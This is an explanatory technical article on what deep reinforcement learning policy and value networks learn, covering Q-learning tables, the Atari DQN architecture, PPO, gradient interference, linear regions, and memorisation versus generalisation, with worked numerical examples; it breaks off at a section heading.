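# What Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Networks Learn, and How Far Their Internal Representations Can Be Read

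## From a table of state-action values to a policy network

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical reward, without being told the correct action for each situation. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent contains a neural network with several layers. In an early landmark, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at the company DeepMind (2013) trained one network design on seven Atari video games. The agents learned only from the picture on the screen, the changes in score, the signal that a game had ended and the list of legal moves. They beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. Later systems have scored far higher, and others have learned to play chess and Go and to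 control robots.

Such an agent uses a policy network, a neural network that takes an observation and outputs an action or a probability for each action. A person can watch it play well for hours and still not know what rule it follows. Older agents didn't have this problem because they stored what they had learned in a table that a person could read.

### A corridor of four cells

For example, an agent might move along a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4. It starts in cell 1 and moves left or right at each step (moving left in cell 1 leaves it where it is). Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

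The state is the full situation of the environment at a given moment, which here is the cell number. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent. In the corridor the two are the same, but in general, as Ahilan (2023) points out in *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning*, the environment's state is hidden and the agent receives only observations. The actions are left and right. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy in this corridor is "always go right".

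A value function estimates the total future reward from a state, or from an action taken in a state. Later rewards usually count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, moving right from cell 3 is worth 1 because the reward comes immediately. Moving right is worth 0.9 from cell 2 and 0.81 from cell 1.

The agent starts out ignorant of these numbers. A tabular method stores a separate number for every state or state-action pair and corrects the numbers from experience. The corridor needs six entries, for three cells and two actions (the episode is over in cell 4, so nothing remains to choose there). The best-known correction rule is Q-learning. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, the rule is

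q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α, the learning rate, sets how far each correction goes. The bracket holds the error: the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the best next move, minus the old estimate.

Let every entry start at 0, with α = 0.5, and let the agent happen to walk straight to the end. The first two steps change nothing, since the reward and all the entries are 0. The step from cell 3 into cell 4 pays 1, so the entry for "cell 3, right" rises to 0.5. In the second episode the step out of cell 1 again changes nothing. Then the agent moves right from cell 2 into cell 3, where the best entry is now 0.5:

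q(2, right) ← 0 + 0.5 × [ 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 ] = 0.225

| Cell and action | Before this update | After this update | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |
| 1, right | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2, left | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |
| 2, right | 0 | **0.225** | 0.9 |
| 3, left | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 3, right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only one of the six entries has changed. With more episodes, the reward affects the estimates for cells further back in the corridor, and the table converges to the values in the last column, provided that the agent keeps trying both moves in every cell and the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule. What the agent has learned about cell 2 is stored in two numbers. Erasing them makes the agent forget cell 2 but leaves its estimates for cells 1 and 3 unchanged until the next round of learning.

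### Why screens defeat the table

The textbook section *3.9 Optimality and Approximation* gives the standard reason for abandoning tables, that many cases of practical interest have far more states than a table could have entries. For Atari games, Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale, shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels, and gave the network the last four frames together, because a single frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is travelling. These four frames have 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 pixels, each with 256 possible levels of grey, so there are 256²⁸²²⁴, or about 10⁶⁷⁹⁷⁰, possible inputs. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, according to Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation*.

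This count somewhat overstates the problem, because nearly all of those inputs are grey static that no game would display. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the console's working memory is only 1,024 bits long yet captures the true state of the game. There are therefore at most 2¹⁰²⁴ distinct game states, or about 10³⁰⁸, which is still too many to store in a table.

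A table of state-action values is impractical less because of its size than because it cannot generalise. The agent needs rows only for the screens it meets. Mnih and colleagues trained for ten million frames, so the table would need at most ten million rows, which a computer can store. But such a table would be close to useless in play, because a screen that differs from a stored one by a single pixel has its own row, which is empty. Mnih and colleagues call the basic tabular approach "totally impractical" because it estimates each value separately, "without any generalisation". The agent needs a way to apply what it learned on one screen to the many screens that resemble it.

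The network that replaced the table is small. *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues, 2015) gives the size of the standard Atari network, in the enlarged version that DeepMind published in 2015, as 1,693,362 adjustable numbers for a game with 18 actions. Networks have grown since, but not enough to matter here. The agent in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), which takes a 96 by 96 colour picture, has 4,416,720. A few million numbers are too few to store a separate value for each of 10³⁰⁸ states, or even for each frame of a single training run. Each number therefore helps determine the values for many screens, so a correction made for one screen can disturb the values for others.

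### What the network consists of

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. Most of the networks discussed here use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5 outputs 1 for the inputs 1 and 0.5. For the inputs 0.2 and 0.9 its sum is −1, so it outputs 0. A unit's output for a given input is called its activation, and it can change with every new screen even though the weights and biases change only during training.

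In a fully connected layer, every unit has a weight for every activation in the previous layer. Convolutional layers process images with fewer weights. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small block of weights, and applies each filter at regularly spaced positions across the image. Each filter's results form a grid of activations called a channel. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that responds to a ball in the top left corner also responds to the same ball at the bottom right. This design gives the network some of the generalisation that the table lacked, even before any learning takes place.

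The standard Atari network has three convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and an output layer. Its parts add up exactly to the total that Sorokin and colleagues report:

| Layer | Make-up | Activations | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 32 filters, 8 × 8 pixels, across 4 frames | 32 channels of 20 × 20 | 8,224 |
| Convolutional 2 | 64 filters, 4 × 4, across 32 channels | 64 channels of 9 × 9 | 32,832 |
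| Convolutional 3 | 64 filters, 3 × 3, across 64 channels | 64 channels of 7 × 7 | 36,928 |
| Fully connected | 512 units | 512 | 1,606,144 |
| Output | 18 units, one per action | 18 | 9,234 |
| Total | | | 1,693,362 |

The fully connected layer holds about 95 per cent of the network's parameters. The convolutional filters, which people from image recognition would naturally examine, hold less than 5 per cent. Parameter counts are only a crude guide to where the learning happened, since a large layer can be mostly idle, but the proportion is a reason not to judge the whole network by its filters.

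The last layer, or head, depends on what the network must output. The head in the table above gives one value per action, so a single pass through the network produces the equivalent of a whole row of the corridor table. A policy head also has one output per action, but it converts the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. A value head is a single unit that estimates future reward from the present state. Many agents have both a policy head and a value head. For example, *An Atari Model Zoo* describes two training methods, A2C and IMPALA, that keep the Atari network's layers and add a value output. Robots need continuous actions, such as the force to apply at a joint, so their policy head usually outputs the centre of a bell curve from which the agent draws its action.

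### DQN and PPO

Many of the agents that researchers have tried to interpret were trained with one of two methods. One is DQN, the deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues, which keeps the target of Q-learning but uses the error to adjust the network's shared weights by gradient descent instead of adjusting a single table entry. Successive frames are nearly identical and would skew the training, so the agent stores its experience in a memory and learns from random samples of it. Strictly speaking, the network outputs values, and the agent turns them into a policy by taking the action with the highest value, apart from occasional random moves while learning.

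The other method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the action probabilities directly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to make an action more likely when it led to more reward than the value function predicted, and less likely when it led to less. To prevent one batch of experience from damaging the policy, PPO limits how far the training objective can improve by changing an action's probability. The limit is a set fraction of the old probability, typically 20 per cent. For example, if an action had probability 0.50, raising it beyond 0.60 does not improve the objective any further.

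Clipping made a large difference on seven simulated robot tasks. With scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) still counts PPO among the most popular methods that learn from the current policy's own experience, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a replacement for it.

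In PPO, the policy and the value function may share layers or use separate networks. Schulman and colleagues kept them separate in their robot experiments and describe a combined training objective for the shared case. Sharing layers makes the policy harder to interpret, because a feature found in them may serve only to predict reward and play no part in choosing the action.

### Two questions and three grades of evidence

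In the corridor, the association between "cell 2" and "go right" was stored in a known place in the table. The Atari agent also reliably takes certain actions on certain screens, but no one can say in advance where its network stores those associations.

A second question is what the layers in between compute. Image classifiers, which learn to name the object in a photograph, are known for hierarchical features that progress from edges to textures, parts and whole objects in successive layers. An Atari network has the same kind of convolutional layers, which is a reason to expect similar features, but it is trained differently. A classifier learns from a correct label for every picture, while an agent learns from a reward that Mnih and colleagues describe as "frequently sparse, noisy and delayed", and that reward doesn't favour features that make no difference to the score. They conjectured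 in 2013 that their network might learn features "directly relevant to discriminating action-values", and their argument would hold equally well if those features looked nothing like a classifier's.

Claims about what a network has learned vary greatly in strength. We can use the game Seaquest as an example. The player steers a submarine that must surface before its oxygen runs out, and an on-screen gauge shows how much is left. Suppose someone claims that a trained network represents the oxygen level.

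The claim may mean that the oxygen level can be decoded from a layer. A researcher records the layer's activations on many frames and trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from activations, and the probe gets the oxygen level right on new frames. The layer then contains the information, but so did the pixels, and the layer may pass it along without any later part of the network using it.

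A stronger claim is that the network uses the oxygen level. Testing this requires a causal intervention, in which the researcher changes an activation or weight and observes whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Suppose the screen shows a full oxygen gauge, and the researcher overwrites some activations with the values they take when oxygen is low. If the submarine then heads for the surface, those activations influence the decision. The experiment does not show how the network computes them from the pixels.

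The strongest evidence is a trace of the computation through the weights, showing which filters detect the oxygen gauge, how later units combine their outputs, and which sums then raise the output for "up". A good trace would let the researcher predict which weights to change to make the submarine surface earlier. Only this kind of evidence shows how the weights produce the association between low oxygen and "up".

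Some published evidence does not fit into a single grade. Sorokin and colleagues built an agent with an attention mechanism, a component that assigns a weight to each of 49 regions of the screen and passes on the weighted sum of their features. On one Seaquest frame, most of the weight fell on the oxygen gauge, and it shifted to the submarine as the submarine rose. They took such maps as insight into the logic of the agent's behaviour. The maps go beyond decoding because the weights control how much of each region reaches the output, but they show only locations. It would take an intervention to establish whether the network had extracted the oxygen level from that region, and whether a fuller gauge would have kept the submarine down.

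## How network weights store which action goes with which state

Each update to the corridor table changed one entry, whereas each correction to a policy network slightly changes a large share of its weights. We can find out where the network stores an association by following one correction and working out how it changes the network's output for states the agent did not visit.

### How one correction spreads

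Let f(s) be one output of the network in state s, for example the value of moving left, and suppose that this output is too low by δ. Gradient descent computes the gradient of f(s), a list that gives, for each weight, how fast the output rises as that weight rises. With g(s) for this list and α for the step size, the correction is

w ← w + α · δ · g(s)

Now take another state s′. Its output depends on the same weights, so it changes too. For a small step, the change is the sum, over all weights, of how far each weight moved times how sensitive f(s′) is to it:

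change in f(s′) ≈ α · δ · [ g(s) · g(s′) ]

The bracketed term is the dot product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. It is large when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same direction. It is zero when they depend on different weights or when the positive and negative products cancel, and it is negative when raising one output lowers the other. The formula is approximate because the gradients change as the weights change.

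For a linear function with two weights, f(s) = w·s, the gradient is simply s and the formula is exact. Let s1 = (1, 0) and s2 = (0.8, 0.6), with a step size of 0.5 and an error of 1 at s1. The step adds (0.5, 0) to the weights. The output rises by 0.5 at s1 and by 0.4 at s2, although the agent never trained on s2. Two more states complete the picture:

| State | Dot product with s1 | Change in output |
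|---|---|---|
| s1 = (1, 0) | 1 | +0.5 |
| s2 = (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| s3 = (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| s4 = (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | −0.3 |

A table of state-action values is a special case of a linear network, in which the gradients for different state-action pairs never overlap. For the corridor agent, this network has six inputs, one for each pair of cell and action. The input for the current pair is 1 and the other five are 0 (a "one-hot" input). The dot product of two different one-hot inputs is 0, and that of an input with itself is 1. A correction changes the current pair's weight by α · δ and leaves the other five unchanged, which is the tabular update.

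If a linear network starts with all its weights at zero, its final weights are the sum of every correction α · δ · s added during training. Its output at s′ is therefore the sum of every α · δ, each multiplied by the dot product of its state s with s′, so corrections made in states similar to s′ count most. The weights don't store the corrections separately.

Deep networks complicate this because their gradients change during training, so two states that overlapped early on may not overlap later. Theorists avoid the problem by studying infinitely wide networks, in which the dot product of two states' gradients (known there as the neural tangent kernel) stays constant. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, used this to derive an exact formula for how a value function evolves while the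 agent trains on changing batches of experience, and tested it on a small deterministic grid world. Infinitely wide networks are a useful proxy for real, finite ones, but Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such linearised accounts leave out how the network's features change.

A network's features determine how much the gradients for two screens overlap. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for a weight is the activation that enters it times the sensitivity of the output to the unit it feeds. A ReLU unit that is off on either screen therefore adds nothing to the overlap. A correction made on one Atari screen carries over to another to the extent that both screens activate the same units and those units push the output in the same direction. The features therefore determine which situations will share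 an action, which is a practical reason to look for them.

The same derivation applies to policy heads. In a basic policy-gradient step, f(s) is the logarithm of an action's probability, and δ is the amount by which the outcome exceeded the value function's prediction. A step that makes "jump" more likely in front of one pit also makes it more likely in front of every pit that activates the same units.

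### Generalisation and interference

The agent got the extra 0.4 at s2 without additional training. This is generalisation if the correct output there is also higher, but if the correct output is lower, the change makes the output worse and is usually called interference. Usage varies somewhat. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) calls the dot product itself interference, whatever its sign. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) also treats generalisation between states and interference as one phenomenon, equivalent to gradient alignment in a first-order approximation.

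Suppose the correct outputs are 1 at s1 and −1 at s2, and the weights start at zero. After the step above, the outputs are 0.5 and 0.4. The error at s2 is now −1.4, so a step there adds (−0.56, −0.42) to the weights. The output at s2 falls to −0.3, closer to its target, but the output at s1 falls from 0.5 to −0.06, which erases what the agent had learned about s1.

The network can store both answers, since the weights (1, −3) give exactly 1 and −1. Training will reach these weights if the agent keeps alternating between the two states. But if the agent moves to s2 and stays there, the output at s1 ends up at −0.62.

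Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a larger version of this situation in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*. Their world has two unconnected rooms, each 20 by 20 cells. The agent should head for the bottom right corner in room one and the top left in room two. The observation includes the room number, so the agent has the information to tell the rooms apart. A third of the way through training, the experimenters moved the agent from room one to room two, and a DQN agent's performance in room one collapsed. A linear agent with fixed features, separate for each room, kept its performance because its corrections for room two could not change the weights for room one.

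To measure interference in more complex environments, Liu and colleagues check whether an update increases the squared prediction error on stored experience. Across architectures and training settings, agents with more interference had less stable performance. This is a correlation, but training methods they designed to reduce interference improved stability in several classic control tasks.

Interference may also explain why some agents stop improving. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) describes an agent, Rainbow-CTS, that never passed a score of 6,660 and stayed stuck in the same room however long it trained. According to the paper, this happened because the network could not learn the next part of the game without degrading the policy that had brought it there. Liu and colleagues write only that such plateaus are "presumably" due to interference.

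### How close trained networks come to a table

A network whose gradients overlap less has less interference but also generalises less. Bengio and colleagues found that learning from rewards pushes value networks towards less overlap and weaker generalisation.

To compare reinforcement learning agents fairly with image classifiers, researchers turned image classification into a game. The agent starts with an 8 by 8 pixel window at the centre of a hidden picture. At each step it can either move the window, which uncovers more of the picture, or guess the class. The episode ends with a correct guess or after 20 steps. The researchers trained agents and ordinary classifiers with the same architectures and measured the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training images and on new ones.

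Less gradient overlap was associated with a smaller gap among classifiers (the correlation exceeded 0.9) but a larger gap among agents that learn values. For value-learning agents, the correlation was strong when Bengio and colleagues used a single, sufficiently large training set size, but too weak to show a clear trend when they pooled all sizes. Results for agents trained by policy gradient were mixed.

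Bengio and colleagues corrected networks on single frames of the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man, Asterix and Seaquest, and measured how the error changed on frames up to 30 steps before and after. When the network learned from fixed targets taken from an expert agent's play, a correction also reduced the error on neighbouring frames, up to about ten steps away. With Q-learning, this benefit was more than ten times smaller, and with two of the optimisers the error on neighbouring frames rose slightly. Bengio and colleagues conclude that Q-learning leads networks to memorise their training data in a way "not unlike table lookup".

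They attribute this to the training targets, which in Q-learning contain the agent's own estimate for the next state, as in the corridor. Suppose six successive states have no rewards or discounting, and the agent's estimates for them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Each estimate is 1 lower than the next, so overlap helps because raising one estimate also raises its neighbours, which are too low as well. If the estimates are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, the errors are just as large but alternate in sign, so a correction that spreads to the neighbours moves about half of them the wrong way. Early in training, a network's estimates are often jagged like this. When Bengio and colleagues made the targets depend less on the network's own estimates and more on the rewards that followed, the gradients of neighbouring frames became more alike.

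Lyle and colleagues measured the same tendency with a different tool. They take a set of stored transitions, apply one training step for each in turn, always from the same starting weights, and record in a matrix how each step changes the output at all the states. For s1 and s2 above, with a step size of 0.5 and an error of 1, the matrix is

| Training step on | Change at s1 | Change at s2 |
|---|---|---|
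| s1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| s2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The two rows are nearly the same, so one pattern of change describes most of the matrix. A table of values would give 0.5 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, with a separate pattern for every state. Lyle and colleagues call the number of non-negligible patterns the update rank. It is 1 for a network with a single weight and equals the number of states for a table.

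Untrained DQN networks had a low update rank. In Atari games with frequent rewards, the rank rose markedly within about five million frames, and the update matrix came to resemble that of a lookup table. Without any reward, the rank stayed low. Lyle and colleagues also compared value and policy networks on ProcGen, a suite of 16 games with procedurally generated levels (created at random by rule). When the two networks shared no weights, the value network had a clearly higher rank in every game early in training, though the policy network sometimes overtook it later.

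These experiments change the weights directly and measure the effect on the output. They show how far learning about one state spreads to others, but they do not identify the features through which it spreads. An agent's value network may therefore be closer to a lookup table than its policy network is.

Training a fresh network to imitate a finished agent can undo some of the memorisation. Lyle and colleagues tested this on Atari and ProcGen. On Atari, adding noise to the screen changed the copies' chosen actions less often than the originals'. On ProcGen, copies of PPO agents did clearly better than the originals on new levels in five games, including Bigfish and Climber. The copies learned from fixed targets, which fits the explanation that changing targets cause the memorisation.

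Recent work tries to control overlap. One method discourages training from causing unwanted changes to the outputs in states outside the current batch, known as churn. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes this method as suppressing the dot products between the gradients of different states, which brings the network closer to a table. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) reports on a model trained by reinforcement learning on both mathematics and question answering. The gradients for the two domains stayed almost perpendicular over the network as a whole, yet performance in mathematics later dropped. A dot product over all weights can miss a conflict in one part of the network because it sums the contributions of every part.

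### A patchwork of linear rules

The gradient formula describes how associations enter the weights. Once trained, a ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function. On any input, each unit is either on (its weighted sum is positive) or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so one linear rule maps input to output. When the input changes enough to switch a unit, a different linear rule applies.

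For example, a policy with two ReLU units might compute a force a from a position x:

a = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1)

| Region | First unit | Second unit | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | off | off | a = 0 | x = −0.5 gives 0 |
| x from 0 to 1 | on | off | a = x | x = 0.5 gives 0.5 |
| x above 1 | on | on | a = 2 − x | x = 3 gives −1 |

The three rules give the same force at their borders, so the force never jumps. Engineers also design controllers this way by hand, with a separate linear rule for each range of operating conditions.

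Unlike the rows of a table, the rules for different regions are not independent, because each weight affects every region in which its unit is on. Changing the −2 to −1 changes only the rule above 1, which becomes a constant force of 1. Doubling the weight on the first unit changes two rules, to a = 2x and a = 2. Rewriting the rule for one region can therefore change the rules for others.

Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to recover the rule in a region by setting to zero every weight-matrix column that carries the output of an inactive unit, then multiplying the matrices of all the layers together. The result describes exactly how the weights turn an input in that region into an action, which is the strongest grade of evidence, but it is almost useless for understanding an Atari agent. The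 four hidden layers of the standard Atari network have 21,632 ReLU units, and the rule for a single screen has 28,224 coefficients for each action. The next screen will probably switch some units on or off, so a different rule will apply.

Counting regions is more informative, because the count limits how finely a policy can distinguish situations. Cohan and colleagues tested the expectation that training adds many regions along the paths an agent takes most often, giving it finer control there. They used PPO to train policy networks on four simulated locomotion tasks (HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer). They tried 18 network shapes, with 32 to 192 units in one to four hidden layers, and repeated each run five times. Then they followed the straight lines between successive states of an episode and calculated every point at which a unit switched on or off.

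On HalfCheetah, the number of crossings between regions along a fixed path recorded from the fully trained policy rose gradually during training, ending about 50 per cent higher than in the untrained network. Paths made of random actions ended up with a similar density of regions. Density depended mainly on the number of units and slightly on depth. Dividing it by the number of units brought all the networks to within about 30 per cent of one another. Along the agent's own changing path, density fell during training because the path grew longer as the simulated cheetah learned to run.

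These numbers are evidence against the idea that a policy network stores a dense catalogue of the states it visits. A randomly initialised network already has most of its regions. Training moves their borders somewhat but mainly changes the rules inside them. Cohan and colleagues likewise attribute the complexity of the final policy to fine-tuning rather than to an increase in the number of regions.

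The number of regions is a crude measure of complexity because it does not reflect how much the rules in neighbouring regions differ. The tasks are also narrow, since three of the four involve a repeating gait and the fourth a repeating swimming stroke. However, the count rose in a similar, gradual way on a non-cyclic task, landing a spacecraft, and late in training with a second algorithm. It did not rise this way in networks trained to imitate an expert's recorded actions, so how an agent gathers its experience seems to affect its regions.

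### How little a policy needs to store

These tasks may need very few regions, since training adds so few. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, trained linear policies on the standard simulated locomotion tasks and got results competitive with deep networks. A linear policy has only one region. For HalfCheetah, it multiplies 17 body measurements by a matrix of 102 weights to get 6 joint forces.

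Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) reached the same conclusion without gradients, in *Simple Random Search Provides a Competitive Approach to Reinforcement Learning*. Their method makes small random changes to the weights of a linear policy, tests each change and its opposite, and moves the weights towards the versions that earned more reward. It matched the deep methods of the time on these tasks. The linear policy stores the whole association between states and actions in a grid of numbers small enough to print on a page.

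A small policy can be sufficient for a benchmark and still be brittle, partly because of how the tasks are set up. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that the usual training set-up, in which every episode starts from nearly the same posture, produced policies that worked only near one habitual path. Policies trained from varied starting postures could recover from more situations.

Atari screens are harder to map to actions because a single pixel carries little information. In *Playing Atari with Six Neurons*, Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux (2018) used two components. One learned to compress each screen into a short code, and the other, a network of 6 to 18 units, chose the action from that code. On a selection of games, these networks scored comparably to networks with about a hundred times as many units.

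In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) wrote the features by hand. A typical feature records that a patch of one colour lies at a certain offset from a patch of another colour, on the current screen or a moment earlier. A linear value function on top of these features was competitive with DQN. The agent is simple in form but large, with millions of features.

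Both Atari results suggest that most of the difficulty is in describing the screen, and that a simple function can map a good description to an action. They do not show that DQN separates these two steps in the same way. A large network may learn a small solution or an inefficient one spread over all its weights, and we can only find out which by examining that network.

### When a network acts like a table

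A large enough network can also store an action for each training situation separately, much as a table does. An agent that has done this can score as well on the training levels as one that has learned a general rule, so researchers test agents on levels outside the training set.

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on one level of a simple version of Zelda came close to the maximum score on that level, but on other levels they often scored lower than a policy that pressed buttons at random. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, systematically studied standard agents and found that they "could overfit in various ways". In their mazes, the agents had a large capacity to memorise particular levels.

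Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many levels it takes to get past this. They created CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A computer generates each level from a number, so the supply is practically endless. They trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each. They used two networks: the standard Atari design and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. The figures are percentages of levels solved:

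| Training levels | Atari design, training levels | Atari design, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training levels | IMPALA-CNN, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels and two thirds of new ones, so even these agents had learned more than a list of which action goes with which state. With more training levels, the gap in performance between training and new levels closed, and the deeper network needed far fewer levels to close it. This counts against the idea that a network generalises because it lacks the room to memorise, since the deeper network did as well as the shallower one on 100 training levels and far better on new levels once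 it had 500 or more to learn from.

Agents needed still more varied training to generalise in random mazes. The agent sees only the 9 by 9 cells around it and must find a goal. After training on 1,000 mazes, it solved 92 per cent of those mazes and 68 per cent of new ones. The gap disappeared with about 128,000 training mazes.

A harder version of CoinRun, with coins scattered over many platforms, gives perhaps the clearest sign of a change in what agents store. Their average score on the training levels was 14.0 with 100 levels, fell to 10.4 with 1,600, and then rose to 15.2 with 409,600. A lookup table of states and actions would only score lower as levels were added, because the same amount of training would leave less practice for each level. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the later rise to skills that carry over between training levels. One possible explanation for the fall and rise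 is that agents can memorise 100 levels but not 1,600, and that with enough variety their general skills become good enough to replace memory.

All of this evidence comes from behaviour. A drop in score on new levels is what memorisation would cause, but an agent that relied on a misleading visual cue would also fail there, without having memorised any level. The scores alone can't separate the two or locate anything in the weights. (Training on more levels also seems to make an agent's features easier for people to read.)

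Atari games allow an even cruder form of memorisation. The original console has no true source of randomness, so the same button presses from the same start always produce the same game. A fixed list of presses can therefore earn a high score without using the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the problem with the Brute, a program that searches for good sequences of presses and ignores the screen. Its scores fell sharply under "sticky actions", a rule that makes the console repeat the previous press a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chooses.

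A policy network that sees only the last four frames can't follow such a list directly, because it has no count of the steps taken. It can do the equivalent by recognising each screen on a familiar path and repeating the button press that worked there before. A score counter or clock on the screen would be enough to tell the moments apart. Sticky actions make this harder by pushing the agent off the familiar path, but Cobbe and colleagues note that in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, sticky actions and random starting positions often failed to prevent agents from memorising levels.

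Adding randomness during training did improve results on new levels in CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, and in a separate test rewarded the agent for varying its choices. Either change helped more than penalizing large weights, randomly switching off units or hiding parts of the screen. Randomness often puts the agent in slightly unfamiliar positions, so memorizing exact positions is less useful.

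### An agent with an explicit memory

Some agents, by contrast, do keep a table. In *Neural Episodic Control* (2017), Pritzel, Uria and colleagues at DeepMind gave an agent a separate memory of up to 500,000 entries for each action. A convolutional network turns the screen into a short list of numbers, which serves as the key for an entry. Each entry also holds an estimate of the reward that followed when the agent took that action.

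To value an action on a new screen, the agent finds the 50 stored keys nearest to that screen's key and averages their estimates, weighting each by roughly 1 divided by its squared distance, so closer keys count more. If there were only two neighbours, one at a squared distance of 0.1 with an estimate of 1 and the other at 0.9 with an estimate of 0, their weights would be 10 and about 1.1, and the action's value would be 0.9.

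A single success can change the agent's behaviour at once because the agent stores it as a new entry in memory instead of slightly adjusting millions of shared weights. Pritzel and colleagues found that their agent learned much faster than DQN and similar agents early in training, but agents without such a memory overtook it in many games after longer training.

A researcher can list the 50 past experiences that produced one of this agent's decisions, and can remove an experience from its memory by deleting the entry. Neither is possible in an ordinary policy network, where each experience remains only as a small contribution to a sum. But this agent's keys come from a trained convolutional network, whose weights determine which screens lie close together and thus which memories the agent uses. Part of the association between state and action is still stored in weights that nobody can read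 directly.

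## What reinforcement learning does to a network's representations during training

An image classifier trains on a fixed set of pictures whose labels never change. A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data by playing, so the screens it trains on change whenever its policy changes. Its target values also change, because they come partly from its own network. In many games most steps bring no reward, so the agent can go a long time with almost nothing to learn from except its own estimates.

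### Targets that move with the weights

The Q-learning rule corrects each estimate towards a target:

y = r + γ · max q(s′, a′)

Only the reward r in the target comes from the environment. The rest is the network's own estimate, so researchers call the target bootstrapped. In the corridor table, correcting the entry for "cell 2, right" left its target unchanged, because the target depended on the entries for cell 3. In a network, the same weights produce both the estimate and the target, so correcting the estimate can also change the target.

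Suppose state A always leads to state B, there is no reward, and γ is 0.9. A network with a single weight w gives A the value w and B the value 2w. If w starts at 1, the target for A is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The table below shows what happens when the agent trains only on the step from A to B, with a step size of 0.5. The last two columns show a tabular method that starts from the same values.

| Updates | Network: value of A | Network: target | Tabular: value of A | Tabular: target |
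|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.52 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 3.53 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.74 | 4.94 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The tabular estimate approaches its target, while the network's target moves away faster than the estimate can follow. (The correct value is 0 in both cases. Training on what happens after B as well, with small enough steps, would bring w back down.)

DQN reduces this problem by computing targets from a delayed copy of the network. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studies a version in which the agent refreshes the copy every 120,000 frames (7,500 updates). The targets stay fixed between refreshes and then all change at once.

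An agent can avoid bootstrapping by training on the Monte Carlo return, the discounted reward it actually collected by the end of the episode. Experimenters use this as a control. If an effect disappears with Monte Carlo returns, bootstrapping probably caused it.

Most of these experiments use value networks. A PPO policy head has no bootstrapped target for its action probabilities, but its training data still change. Its updates also depend on a value function that usually learns by bootstrapping.

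### Loss of rank

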